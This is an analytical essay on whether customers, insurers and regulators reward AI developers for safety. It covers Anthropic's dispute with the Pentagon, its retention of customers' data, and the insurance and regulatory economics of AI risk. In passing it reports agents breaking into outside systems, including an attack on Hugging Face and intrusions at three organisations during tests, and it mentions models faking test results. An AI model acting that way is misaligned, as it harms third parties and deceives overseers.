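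If the two companies' limits really were similar, consumers may have rewarded one and punished the other because they didn't know what was in OpenAI's deal, or because they doubted that OpenAI would enforce it. That doubt would be fairly reasonable. Anthropic gave up a $200 million contract rather than change its terms, and a company that was only pretending to care would be unlikely to do that unless it expected the publicity to be worth more. OpenAI accepted terms that won it business, which revealed much less about what it would do under pressure.

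Consumers also had little personal stake in the limits. Someone who uses Claude to plan a holiday gets the same answers whether or not the Pentagon can put it in a weapon. Those who switched because of the limits were rewarding how a company treats other people, much as buyers of ethically labelled clothes do. Some, though, may have feared domestic surveillance of themselves.

Software developers, who can switch between models easily, seem to have been choosing them for reasons other than the companies' values. Axios cites February data from OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many companies' models. The most used model came from MiniMax, a Chinese company, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 was fifth. Twelve models were ahead of OpenAI's. Nearly all of this usage came before the dispute, so it doesn't show how programmers reacted to it. But price and performance seem much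 more likely reasons to choose MiniMax than its policy on surveillance.

### Whether the dispute paid for itself

Downloads bring in no money unless people subscribe or persuade their employers to. At the time, commentators disagreed about how much Anthropic could lose. The blogger Scott Alexander put its defence contracts at perhaps 5% of its business, while the technology analyst Ben Thompson argued that the Pentagon's decision "would decimate Anthropic", according to Semafor. The loss depended heavily on how other companies responded, since a defence contractor might find it simpler to stop using Claude altogether than to exclude it only from military work.

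The sign condition gives a rough estimate of how much more customers needed to spend for Anthropic to break even. In a June analysis, the investment research firm PitchBook (2026) put business customers at 80% of Anthropic's revenue. Most of the remaining 20% presumably came from individual subscribers. If Anthropic had lost the whole 5% of its revenue from defence and only individuals had rewarded it, they would have had to spend 25% more. If contractors worth another 10% had also left, that figure would have been 75%. Business customers would have needed to increase their spending by much less, because a 10% increase from them is worth about 8% of total revenue.

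Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, in its public filing for a stock market listing, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). Blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) gives third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, up 45% from the previous quarter. Together these figures imply that revenue grew to about two and a half times its previous level, from about $4.7 billion in the first quarter to $11.6 billion in the second, which was the first full quarter after the Pentagon's decision.

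So far, Thompson's prediction looks wrong. Baystreet.ca's *Anthropic Files IPO Prospectus With Wall Street Regulator* reports that defence contractors dropped Anthropic, but that its private-sector growth accelerated at the same time. The lost $200 million from the Pentagon would have been only 1.2% of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of the year, even if the Pentagon had paid it all in those six months.

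It is much harder to show that the dispute caused any of the growth. Anthropic was already growing extremely fast, for other reasons, before most people had any opinion about its military policy. Its annualised revenue more than tripled in four months, from $1.4 billion in March 2025 to $3 billion in May and nearly $4.5 billion in July, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei* (2025). Most of that revenue came from companies that built Anthropic's models into their own products.

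Existing customers also account for much of the later growth. Anthropic reported a net revenue retention rate of about 900% in September 2026, which means that customers from a year earlier were spending about nine times as much, even after subtracting those who had left or cut back. Total revenue grew about fourteenfold between the first halves of 2025 and 2026. The periods don't match exactly, and Anthropic may calculate retention for only some of its customers. But if both figures are roughly representative, nearly two thirds of the revenue came from customers who had chosen Anthropic well before the dispute. I think a bank or software company is more likely to multiply its AI budget by nine because it has found more uses for AI than because it admires Anthropic's stand.

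Individual users may still have brought in business indirectly. Anthropic describes them to investors as a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", because people who like Claude at home recommend it at work. The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes this passage and notes that Dropbox, Slack and Zoom used the same strategy. Someone who downloaded Claude in protest in February could have persuaded an employer to buy it by summer. The revenue figures can't separate such sales from the rest, so they show that Anthropic could afford to lose the Pentagon's business, but not that its refusal was profitable.

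### What business customers pay for

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has long argued that safety helps sell AI to businesses. In Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025), he attributes the company's commercial success to its goal of building safe AI, saying that businesses want models they can easily control and understand.

The timing of Anthropic's gains seems to support him at first. Ramp, a corporate card and expense-tracking company, measures the share of its business customers that pay each AI developer. Anthropic's share rose from about 9% in May 2025 to 34.4% in April 2026, two months after the Pentagon dispute. OpenAI's share that April was 32.3%, and Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) notes that this was the first time Anthropic had been ahead.

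Ramp's customers are not a random sample of businesses. A company that manages its spending through a young financial technology firm may also be quicker to try new software. The measure counts a firm with one subscription the same as a firm that spends millions. It can also miss companies that get Claude through a cloud provider or inside another product. And because a firm can pay both developers, Anthropic can gain customers without OpenAI losing any.

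OpenAI had recovered by August, though nothing obvious had happened by then to make it look more principled. This weakens the view that businesses were choosing on values. Changes in model quality fit the reversal better. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled in the third quarter, when users disliked several of its Opus models.

Other explanations for Anthropic's rise also have little to do with values. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) credits the company's lead largely to an early focus on business customers, and Baystreet.ca mentions the spread of Anthropic's coding tools. Buyers can easily judge code, so a company that sold the best coding model would have gained customers in 2025 and 2026 whatever its views on autonomous weapons.

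These customers also care about price. An AI consultant told Axios that one client had accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a single month. Matt Rogers, chief executive of the household technology company Mill, called the risk that businesses will switch to cheaper models "existential" and said that some open-source models were just as good. Such buyers may still value safety, but they don't seem willing to pay an unlimited premium for it.

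But coding performance and safety overlap, much as usefulness and alignment did in InstructGPT, so the rival explanation isn't entirely separate from Amodei's. If Anthropic's alignment work made Claude less likely to delete files or fake its test results, some customers who chose it for its coding were paying for that work without thinking of it as safety. Such customers don't reward precautions that a programmer never notices, such as tests for whether a model could help someone build a biological weapon.

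An experiment like the one with the postcard dealer on eBay could separate these motives. Researchers could offer the same model at various prices to randomly chosen firms and tell only some of them about its developer's safety record. Sales figures can't separate them, because every Anthropic customer gets its models, prices, reputation and policies together.

### Customers after the summer incidents

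Two serious failures came to light in July 2026, and customers could learn which developer was responsible for each. OpenAI found that agents it was testing had probably attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during badly configured tests.

Anthropic's accounts for that quarter show no exodus of customers. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports revenue of $17.0 billion from July to September, slightly more than the earlier estimate. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million to a loss of $567 million, but Rijo attributes this to the cost of short-term computing power. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic struggled that quarter relative to OpenAI, even though OpenAI's agents had caused the more notorious incident.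 He blames the quality of Anthropic's models, its data retention rules and possibly a seasonal dip in use.

This is weak evidence that customers don't care. Revenue growth of nearly half in three months can hide the loss of many customers, and large companies often take more than a quarter to replace a supplier. Customers who wanted to leave also had an awkward choice, because both leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, had just had incidents in which their models broke into things.

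The victims were also mostly outsiders. A firm that used ChatGPT to draft contracts got the same service after the attack on Hugging Face as before, so it had reason to worry about future failures but had lost nothing itself. Customers who punish every incident they hear about give developers a reason to keep quiet about the next one. They would do better to distinguish companies that investigate and publish their failures from companies that wait for someone else to find them.

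Anthropic expects customers to have trouble telling developers apart after an accident. It warns investors that a serious incident involving any company's advanced AI could damage the whole industry's reputation and hurt Anthropic's business, even if its own models were not at fault (quoted in Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). Klein and Leffler described this problem for products whose maker the buyer can't identify.

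### The dispute over keeping customers' data

In June 2026 Anthropic announced a safety measure that many of its business customers had reason to dislike. It would keep all prompts and responses from its most powerful models, Mythos and Fable, for 30 days to look for new kinds of cyberattack. It promised not to train its AI on them, but many businesses had come to expect their AI supplier to keep nothing, which law firms and investment banks have obvious reasons to want.

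Rachel Metz reports in Bloomberg's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that Anthropic admitted the policy would be unpopular and pose "real risks to our business success", especially if competitors didn't follow. Customers did complain on social media. OpenAI offers zero retention to eligible customers of its most advanced models, and has begun testing a system that would hide their data from OpenAI even while its models are processing it.

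This is close to a pure case of a positive alignment tax. Keeping the data doesn't improve Claude's answers, and it exposes the customer to leaks and legal demands. Most of the benefit goes to the people an attacker would otherwise have harmed. Customers who object may still care about safety. They may have promised their own clients confidentiality, which is also a value, and OpenAI's offer serves it better.

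The policy may have reduced Anthropic's sales. Mowshowitz lists Fable's data retention among the reasons for the company's slower third-quarter growth, and notes that Anthropic discusses the problem in its filing. He names several causes, so we can't tell how many customers the policy put off. Revenue still grew by 45%, so the effect was either modest or confined to particular kinds of buyer.

Anthropic revised the measure instead of dropping it. TechRadar's *Fable enterprise user data won't be retained by Anthropic* reported the new plan in September, and Anthropic released an early version on 23 November. Businesses must still keep the data for 30 days, but they can now keep it on their own cloud service and hold the encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the data from time to time for signs of sophisticated attacks. If it finds any, the customer gets an alert with the relevant details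 and decides what to do. Anthropic also gets an alert but can't read the data. Anthropic worked on the design with more than 100 customers, including investment banks, technology companies and law firms, and expects the extra storage fees to be trivial.

*Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* (Bonifacic, 2026) presents the policy change as a retreat, but Anthropic also used engineering to reduce its value overhead. Pressure from customers made the company look for a version of the safeguard they would accept, and most of the monitoring seems to have survived.

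The new version is probably weaker against some attackers. It should work well if a criminal has stolen an honest company's account, since the company will want to stop him, but less well if the customer is the attacker, because the customer holds the data and decides how to respond. Anthropic would know that something had triggered an alert and could presumably ask questions or close the account, but it would have less information. Customers were well placed to notice the original policy's disadvantages for them, but had much less reason to notice what the public might lose when Anthropic changed it.

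### What Anthropic tells investors

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (26 October 2026), the filing US companies make before selling shares to the public, describes the company as a public benefit corporation. Such a corporation must balance its shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people its conduct affects and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's stated purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. A trust whose members have no financial interest in the company generally has the power to elect a majority of its directors.

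The rest of the filing suggests that safety can both help and hurt the business. Anthropic's founders call the company a "deeply values-driven organization", and it warns that if its models improve faster than its safeguards, the resulting incidents could damage its reputation and business. But the filing also reports drawbacks. According to The Indian Express, Anthropic delayed training a powerful new model because of security concerns, and the filing lists the retention policy among the company's problems too.

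Each warning deserves only limited weight, because companies list every risk they can think of in these filings, partly so that investors can't later sue them for hiding one. Anthropic's list takes up 93 of the 335 pages that Boston 25 News counts, compared with 38 of more than 250 for SpaceX. The warnings show how Anthropic's lawyers think it could lose money, but not how likely those losses are. A company that is selling shares also has a reason to present its values as good for business, and Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic plays down both the dangers of AI and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

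### The race to the top

Anthropic hopes that its success will change how its rivals behave. It calls this a "race to the top", in which one developer adopts a safety practice, benefits from it, and so pushes the others to copy it. This works only if the practice brings in enough business, talent or goodwill to put rivals without it at a disadvantage, which takes more than a few loyal customers.

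Sceptics answer that customers buy capability, and that rivals will copy whatever makes a model more capable. The retention dispute supports them. Anthropic warned that its policy would be risky if competitors didn't follow, OpenAI kept offering zero retention, and Anthropic changed its position. The limits on military use are more ambiguous. OpenAI's deal with the Pentagon had similar limits, perhaps because Anthropic's stand had made it embarrassing to sign without them. But OpenAI might have asked for them anyway, and the more accommodating company got the deal.

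A better example for Anthropic came in September, when Amodei called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies and committed Anthropic to this without waiting for others. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same. But customers had no obvious part in this. After a summer of incidents, both companies had good reason to worry about governments and public opinion, and letting evaluators in is a much smaller sacrifice than slowing down.

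Anthropic doesn't seem to expect customers to reward it for slowing down. In Mowshowitz's reading of the filing, it will accept the evaluators on its own but will slow its development only if the rest of the industry does too. It had already dropped its pledge to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. Its core business plan is to use AI to improve its own AI, and it tells investors that it will lose to its rivals if the plan fails.

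## How insurers reward precaution through premiums and exclusions

Most of OpenAI's customers lost nothing when its agents attacked Hugging Face, so they had little reason to punish it. An insurer that had agreed to cover OpenAI's liabilities might have had to pay for the damage. Liability insurance can therefore give insurers a financial reason to reward precautions that protect outsiders, including ones that customers never notice.

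### How a risk becomes a price

An insurer first estimates how often a loss will happen and how large it will be. If a firm has a 4% chance each year of losing $5 million, its expected loss is $200,000 a year. The insurer charges that amount plus a margin for inspections, administration and profit. It can then offer discounts for precautions, send inspectors to check them, and refuse to cover firms that won't cooperate.

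Suppose a precaution costs c per year and cuts the yearly chance of a loss L from p0 to p1. If the insurer passes on a share s of the saving as a lower premium, the precaution pays for the firm when:

s(p0 − p1)L > c

Cutting the annual chance of a $5 million loss from 4% to 2% saves an average of $100,000 a year. A firm that receives half of that saving will spend up to $50,000 a year on the precaution. It won't spend $70,000, even though that is less than the $100,000 the precaution saves.

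Competition between insurers should raise s, because a rival can win the customer with a bigger discount. But a rival that hasn't inspected the firm may not know whether the precaution is real. Dishonest applicants shrink the discount further. If only 60% of the firms that claim to take the precaution really do, the average saving across all the firms that claim it is $60,000, so the honest ones get a smaller discount than their precaution justifies. Customers have the same trouble telling carriers from impostors, but an insurer loses money when it misjudges a firm, so it has reason to spend some on inspection.

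Insurance can also make firms less careful because the insurer pays for the damage, a problem economists call *moral hazard*. An uninsured firm with plenty of assets would keep the whole $100,000 saving from the precaution and would spend up to that amount on it. A deductible, the part of each loss that the customer still pays, reduces moral hazard. With a $1 million deductible, the precaution saves the firm $20,000 directly. If the insurer returns half of its own $80,000 saving, the firm will spend up to $60,000.

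### Steam boilers

Steam boiler insurance was the first to combine cover with regular safety inspections on a large scale. Bartrip's *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain* reports that recorded boiler explosions in Britain killed 209 people in the 1840s and 710 in the 1860s. Many owners didn't understand their equipment, and some workers put bricks on the safety valves to raise the pressure.

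In 1855 the engineer William Fairbairn and 271 steam users founded an inspection association in Manchester. Members paid thirty shillings a year per boiler for regular visits and a written report. The association refused to insure even boilers that had passed inspection, because it thought insurance would make owners careless. From 1859 rival companies offered inspection and insurance together, and they took so much of its business that in 1864 it began to guarantee the boilers it inspected.

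The founders of the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company (now HSB), which opened in the United States in 1866, saw insurance as a way to get boilers inspected. According to the company's own history, the insurance was meant to give owners an incentive to accept inspection and to guarantee that the inspectors did it well.

Fitch's *Some Distinctive Features of Steam Boiler Underwriting* describes a boiler insurer's early prices. An owner with two boilers and $4,000 of cover paid $40 a year if he ran them at eighty pounds of pressure, and up to $60 at higher pressures. He could save money by keeping the pressure low, which the insurer could check on a gauge. When Fitch wrote, around 1916, inspection took about half of all premium income. Inspectors found 178,992 defects in 1915 and classed 22,077 of them as dangerous. Some of those boilers would surely have exploded without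 inspection, though nobody knows how many.

In Britain the system had less effect than its supporters hoped. Britain had between 100,000 and 200,000 boilers in 1870, and independent inspectors visited fewer than 20,000 of them. A witness told Parliament that the firms that paid for inspection were safety-conscious and kept their boilers in good order anyway. If so, inspected boilers had a good safety record partly because their owners were careful.

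Inspectors also had little power over the owners who did sign up. Many owners didn't want to stop production for a full examination. The chairman of one insurer said his company could only refuse to renew the policy on a bad boiler, and he knew of some such boilers that had kept working with disastrous results. Other owners insured a boiler for perhaps £100 just to get a cheap inspection, and an insurer with so little at stake sometimes didn't inspect it.

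British boiler deaths fell from an average of 71 a year in the 1860s to 41 a year between 1878 and 1885, although steam use kept growing. Bartrip thinks private inspection may have helped, but so may stronger steel, better construction, better medical care and a new law on employers' liability. In the United States, boilers still killed 259 people in 1880, according to Hartford's records in Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere*.

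Insurers pass on only the losses that somebody has to pay for. The British insurers mostly priced damage to property, and for much of the century injured workers had almost no chance of winning damages from an employer. A boiler that threatened forty workers therefore cost its owner little more to insure than one that threatened nobody.

### The argument over private regulation

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that insurers can often regulate safety better than governments. A shorter version from the Cato Institute, *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, explains why insurers would want to. Once a customer has paid the premium, every accident prevented saves the insurer money. An insurer that discovers a cheap precaution can also require it, lower the premium by more than the precaution costs, and take customers from its rivals.

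A premium leaves firms more room for judgment than a rule does. A government agency must decide whether to make every firm fit a safety device, but an insurer can offer them all the same discount for fitting one, and only those that can do it cheaply will. Insurers also know things their customers don't, because they see thousands of accidents and most firms see very few. They use this knowledge to advise factories on training, and American car insurers pay for an institute that crash-tests vehicles.

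The best evidence in their article comes from workers' compensation, the insurance that pays employees injured at work. Insurers adjust an employer's premium to its own accident record, and there is some direct evidence that this has made workplaces safer, especially at larger firms. These insurers have advantages that AI insurers lack. Every employer has to buy the cover, the employer pays no matter who was at fault, and injuries are common enough for insurers to tell which workplaces are dangerous.

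The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz call this view the "regulation thesis" and consider it far too optimistic. They argue that deductibles, discounts and inspections mostly repair the damage that insurance itself does to people's incentives. In the $5 million example, the $50,000 discount gives a well-informed firm with enough money only half the incentive to take care that it would have had without insurance. Critics also cite insurers that underpriced policies to win customers or accepted box-ticking in place of real precautions.

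Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, argues that insurers can make firms more careful than they would be without insurance only if something else was already making them careless. Firms may underestimate rare disasters or lack the money to pay for them. They may also spend too little on safety research because competitors can copy the results. An insurer that covers most of an industry can pay for that research and benefit from it through all its customers.

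Trout also distinguishes between accidents that hurt customers and those that hurt outsiders. Customers who know about a danger can take their business elsewhere, so insurers have less to add. Outsiders usually can't, so insurers are most useful in cases like the attack on Hugging Face. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells insurance for AI, so he has an interest in the conclusion, although the company didn't fund the research. His distinction seems right to me, but it only shows where insurers could help.

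### What happened with cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest precedent for insuring AI, since it also covers software that changes quickly and has a short history of losses. At first, many ordinary business policies covered cyberattacks because nobody had thought to exclude them. Insurers then wrote exclusions and sold separate cyber policies. They struggled to price these in the 2010s and, after heavy losses, raised premiums, narrowed their cover and used more data, according to Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025).

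These changes protected the insurers, but they don't show that customers became harder to hack. A general price rise gives a firm no reason to improve its security unless the firm expects better security to lower its premium or improve its chance of getting cover. To reward precautions, insurers must know which ones work and check whether the firm has them. At nine British insurers, the amount of information that application forms collected about an area of security didn't always match how important the underwriters thought that area was.

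Cyber insurance has also covered only a small share of losses. The reinsurer Swiss Re estimated in 2022 that more than 90% worldwide were uninsured. Insurers can also make it harder to learn from an attack. Trout notes that they have sometimes helped policyholders use lawyers to escape liability, and cites research on how legal privilege, which keeps communications with lawyers confidential, undermines cybersecurity.

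A convincing test would compare the number of break-ins at similar firms that did and didn't get a discount for the same precaution. Without such evidence, cyber insurance gives only weak support to the idea that premiums make firms safer. Cyber insurers have a harder job than boiler insurers did in one respect, because attackers look for new weaknesses once the known ones are fixed.

### AI cover in 2026

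AI insurance is going through the same stages faster. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, published three exclusions for generative AI. National Law Review's *Insurance When AI Agents Are the Decision-Makers* explains that they apply to commercial general liability policies, the ordinary cover businesses carry against injuring other people or damaging their property. The broadest excludes bodily injury, property damage and advertising injury (such as defamation) arising from generative AI. The insurer Berkley has gone further with an "absolute" exclusion for any claim arising from anyone's use or development of AI.

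By the middle of 2026, insurers had filed 2,369 generative AI exclusions for these policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Insurers can file an exclusion without using it. AIG told a regulator it had no plans to implement its own immediately, according to aicentral's *The coverage gap*. The standard exclusions are also optional, and Jones Day's *“A-Eye” On Coverage* (2026) argues that many existing policies still cover losses from AI.

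An exclusion that applies to every use of AI treats careful and careless firms alike, so it can't reward precaution through the premium. But it makes a firm pay for its own accidents. A firm with enough money to cover them would keep the full $100,000 saving in the earlier example, which is a stronger incentive than a half-share from an insurer. However, the firm also loses the insurer's advice and inspections, and a small firm may go bankrupt after an accident.

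Exclusions might still help careful developers indirectly. A business that can no longer insure itself against a chatbot's mistakes may ask the chatbot's developer to accept the liability. National Law Review's *The AI Exclusion Wave* recommends that businesses combine insurance with other measures, including protections in their contracts with suppliers. A developer that knows its systems cause fewer losses can offer such protection more cheaply than its rivals.

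Other insurers will cover AI on certain conditions. They add questions about AI to their application forms, cap payouts or require a separate AI endorsement, according to National Law Review's *The New AI Coverage Fight*. Some specialist policies cover a model only for a purpose the customer has declared in advance. Others exclude "black-box" systems that the customer can't explain. If insurers applied this exclusion strictly, they would rule out much of what businesses want to insure, since even developers can't fully explain how their largest models reach an answer.

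AIUC, Trout's employer, comes closest to the approach of the boiler insurers. It combines a standard for AI agents, called AIUC-1, with audits and insurance. An agent that passes the audit is meant to be easier to insure. The audit result could help customers as a restaurant grade helps diners, with the added advantage that the insurer loses money if the grade is wrong.

Nobody seems to have published claims data showing that certified agents cause fewer losses, or that insured companies have become more careful. RAND's *How Insurers Are Responding to AI Risks* (2026) examines incidents, lawsuits, state laws and insurance filings. These show what has gone wrong and what insurers offer or exclude. To learn whether their coverage conditions work, insurers would have to compare claims from customers who met them with claims from similar customers who didn't.

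### Too few losses, or too many at once

An insurer can learn from experience what to charge for covering common accidents, but it learns very slowly about rare ones. If a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, an insurer has a 90% chance of seeing none in ten years. If the yearly chance is 10%, it still has a 35% chance of seeing none. So after ten years without a disaster, the insurer can't be sure which of these risks it is covering, even though one calls for a premium ten times the other. AI developers also replace their models within months, so even a long record may describe systems that nobody uses any more.

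RAND finds that misinformation dominates recorded AI incidents and that lawsuits concentrate on intellectual property. These cases can help an insurer price a defamation claim, but insurers can learn little from them about the worst incidents, such as an agent breaking into a hospital. Fitch thought boiler disasters were as hard to predict as earthquakes and concluded that insurers should provide the best inspections they could. AI insurers could also provide inspections, but they would need tests that predict dangerous behaviour about as well as a crack in a boiler plate predicts an explosion.

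AI also makes it more likely that many customers will suffer losses at the same time. Suppose a thousand firms each have a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. The insurer expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will have to pay more than $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. But if all the firms use the same model, and the danger is that it fails everywhere at once, the insurer pays nothing in most years and $1 billion in a year when it fails. Keeping $1 billion available might cost the insurer $50 million a year, five times the expected loss, and it has to add that cost to its premiums.

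Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon thinks insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims after a failure in a widely used model. In that situation, a customer's own precautions may earn only a small discount, because most of the risk comes from a model it didn't build. Its insurer could charge less for using a safer model, which would reward the model's developer. The insurer might also charge less for using a less popular model, even a somewhat less safe one, because fewer of its other policyholders would suffer the same failure.

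### Harm larger than the firm

Lawyers call a firm *judgment-proof* if its assets are too small to pay for the harm it causes. Such a firm has too little reason to prevent that harm, because it can't lose more than it has.

Suppose an AI company with $200 million in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $2 billion of damage, and could halve that chance for $3 million a year. The precaution would save society $10 million a year on average, but it would save the company only $1 million, because the company can't pay more than its $200 million in assets. The company therefore doesn't take the precaution. It also won't buy full insurance voluntarily, because the premium would have to be at least $20 million a year to cover the expected damage, while the company's own expected loss is only $2 million.

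A law could require the company to buy cover, but the effect would depend on how much. The table assumes that the insurer passes on half of its saving and that any damage above the insured limit still bankrupts the company.

| Compulsory cover | Discount for the precaution | Saving on the company's own assets | Total | Worth $3 million? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $1 million | $1 million | No |
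| $500 million | $1.25 million | $1 million | $2.25 million | No |
| $1 billion | $2.5 million | $1 million | $3.5 million | Yes |
| $2 billion | $5 million | $0 | $5 million | Yes |

Trout cites strong evidence from environmental accidents that firms with too few assets take too little care. Trout also cites research on drilling by the economist Judson Boomhower, which found that compulsory insurance improved outcomes.

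The largest AI developers have far more than $200 million, so they can pay for most accidents themselves, and some already have to. OpenAI had found at most about $300 million of cover for new AI risks by October 2025 and was considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. Semafor notes that the $300 million figure is disputed. Anthropic was paying part of a $1.5 billion settlement with authors from its own funds. Such companies bear their own losses, so they have good reason to prevent a $1 billion loss. But a much larger disaster could exceed their assets, especially as their market value depends on future sales that the disaster might destroy.

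Anthropic warns investors in its stock market filing that its insurance may not cover all the liabilities its models create, and that it may be unable to buy some kinds of AI cover at a reasonable price or at all. In a passage quoted in National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*, it adds that even the whole insurance industry might lack the capacity to cover the harm from a catastrophe. These warnings fit what Kalinich says about correlated losses and what OpenAI found when it looked for cover.

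Trout doesn't expect the market to solve this without help, so he proposes that governments require the few leading developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a single specialised insurer that they own together. A developer couldn't use an insurer that it alone owns, because it would still bear the risk itself. A single insurer would have no rivals to undercut it by skipping inspections. Joint ownership might tempt the developers to go easy on each other, but each would have a reason to want the others inspected because it would help pay for their accidents.

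## How regulators make safety pay

Besides making developers buy insurance, governments can set safety rules themselves. This may help a careful firm, because regulators can fine its careless rivals, shut them out of the market, or force them to spend more on catching up than the careful firm has to spend.

Suppose a careful firm spends $3 per unit on safety and a rival spends nothing, so the rival can undercut it by $3. If regulators fine the rival $10 for each unsafe unit they catch, and they catch one in five, the fines cost the rival an average of $2 per unit and leave it with a $1 advantage. If they ban the rival from selling, many of its customers will go to the careful firm. If the rival complies by spending the same $3, the two firms are level. Compliance puts the careful firm ahead only if it costs the rival more, perhaps $5 because the rival has to redesign a finished product.

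A rule that every firm obeys at the same cost removes the disadvantage of being careful but gives careful firms no advantage. That may be enough for a firm that only wants to be careful without going bankrupt. A careful firm gains an advantage only if its rivals keep breaking the rule or find it harder to follow.

### Do strict rules make firms more competitive?

Michael Porter and Claas van der Linde argued in *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship* (1995) that strict environmental rules, if well designed, can leave firms better off than no rules at all. Economists call this the *Porter hypothesis*. Pollution is often wasted material, and busy managers overlook ways to save it until a rule makes them look. One of their examples is the Dutch flower industry, whose pesticides and fertilisers were polluting soil and groundwater. Under regulatory pressure, growers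 began to raise flowers in water and rock wool inside closed systems. This reduced the pollution. It also gave growers better control over conditions, which improved the flowers and cut handling costs. Firms in a country that regulates early may also get a head start if other countries later adopt similar rules.

Palmer, Oates and Portney replied in *Tightening Environmental Standards* (1995) that profit-seeking firms shouldn't need a law to find savings. They also thought that a few success stories couldn't show what happens on average.

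The evidence mostly doesn't support the claim that environmental regulation pays for itself. *Environmental Policy, Innovation and Performance* (Lanoie et al., 2011), which used data from about 4,200 facilities in seven industrial countries, found strong evidence that regulation leads to environmental innovation, but no evidence that the innovation more than pays for the regulation. *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Greenstone, List and Syverson, 2012) estimated that stricter air quality rules lowered productivity at polluting plants by 4.8%. But there are exceptions. *Environmental Regulation and Productivity* (Berman and Bui, 2001) found that oil refineries around Los Angeles became more productive under very strict rules, while refineries elsewhere became less productive.

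However, studies like these compare regulated firms with unregulated ones. When a careful firm and its rivals face the same rule, the careful firm benefits if the rule costs its rivals more, even if the whole industry becomes a little less productive.

The modest version of the hypothesis seems plausible for AI. Customers' objections led Anthropic to redesign its data retention policy, and a regulator that sets a goal but lets companies choose how to meet it might prompt similar work.

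### The charge against incumbents

Established firms have a selfish reason to ask for rules that can hurt their rivals. Salop and Scheffman (1983) showed in *Raising Rivals' Costs* that a firm can profit from a change that makes its whole industry more expensive, as long as its rivals' costs rise by more than its own. Unlike a price war, this doesn't require the firm to sell at a loss.

A large firm can benefit from regulation even if it is no safer than its rivals. If a rule costs every developer $10 million a year in paperwork, it takes 0.1% of revenue from a company with $10 billion in sales and 10% from one with $100 million. Something similar happened after the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, took effect in 2018. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found that websites cut their use of outside technology suppliers by 15% for visitors from the EU.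 They were more likely to drop small suppliers, so the market became 17% more concentrated. Most of this effect had faded by the end of 2018, but it lasted among advertising suppliers.

Large AI developers now face the same charge. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to lobby for rules that would give them an anti-competitive "moat", according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026). Rules can also favour incumbents if only incumbents know them. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that smaller developers were unhappy in August, when the White House discussed rules for the most advanced models with the largest AI companies.

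OpenAI has published a blueprint for a federal framework that includes outside audits and a "procurement gate", which would presumably restrict government contracts to developers that meet the requirements. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the most important requirements depend on prerequisites the blueprint doesn't state. If officials can't yet compare developers' safety, they may approve whoever produces the most documents. They could also use the gate to exclude a company over its values, much as the Pentagon dropped Anthropic.

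The charge that companies support safety rules to hurt their rivals is hard to assess from motives alone, because careful and predatory companies would both support a rule that costs their rivals more. Raising rivals' costs is also how a rule rewards firms that were already careful. A rule rewards safety if a small, careful developer can follow it cheaply, but it rewards size if compliance requires a large legal department. Several recent laws place their heaviest duties on the largest developers in an attempt to keep compliance cheap for small ones.

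### A game in which regulators may not enforce

A rule only helps a careful developer if somebody enforces it. *Trust AI Regulation?* (Alalawi, Bova and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which regulators, who can be for-profit audit firms, can save money by not enforcing the rules. Each encounter involves one user, one developer and one regulator, each from a separate population. The user chooses whether to adopt the developer's AI system, the developer chooses whether to build it safely or cut corners, and the regulator chooses whether to enforce the rules. Members of each population then tend to copy peers who are doing better.

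A safe developer pays c_P for safety. An unsafe one pays nothing, but it loses u if the user adopts its system and the regulator enforces the rules. Either kind earns b_P from sales if the user adopts. With a safety cost of 1 and a punishment of 3, the payoffs are:

| User adopts | Regulator enforces | Safe developer | Unsafe developer | Safe developer's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | b_P − 1 | b_P − 3 | +2 |
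| Yes | No | b_P − 1 | b_P | −1 |
| No | Yes | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| No | No | −1 | 0 | −1 |

Safety pays only when the user adopts and the regulator enforces. If a share x of users adopt and a share z of regulators enforce, this happens in a fraction x·z of encounters. The safe developer's average advantage is therefore:

−c_P + u·x·z

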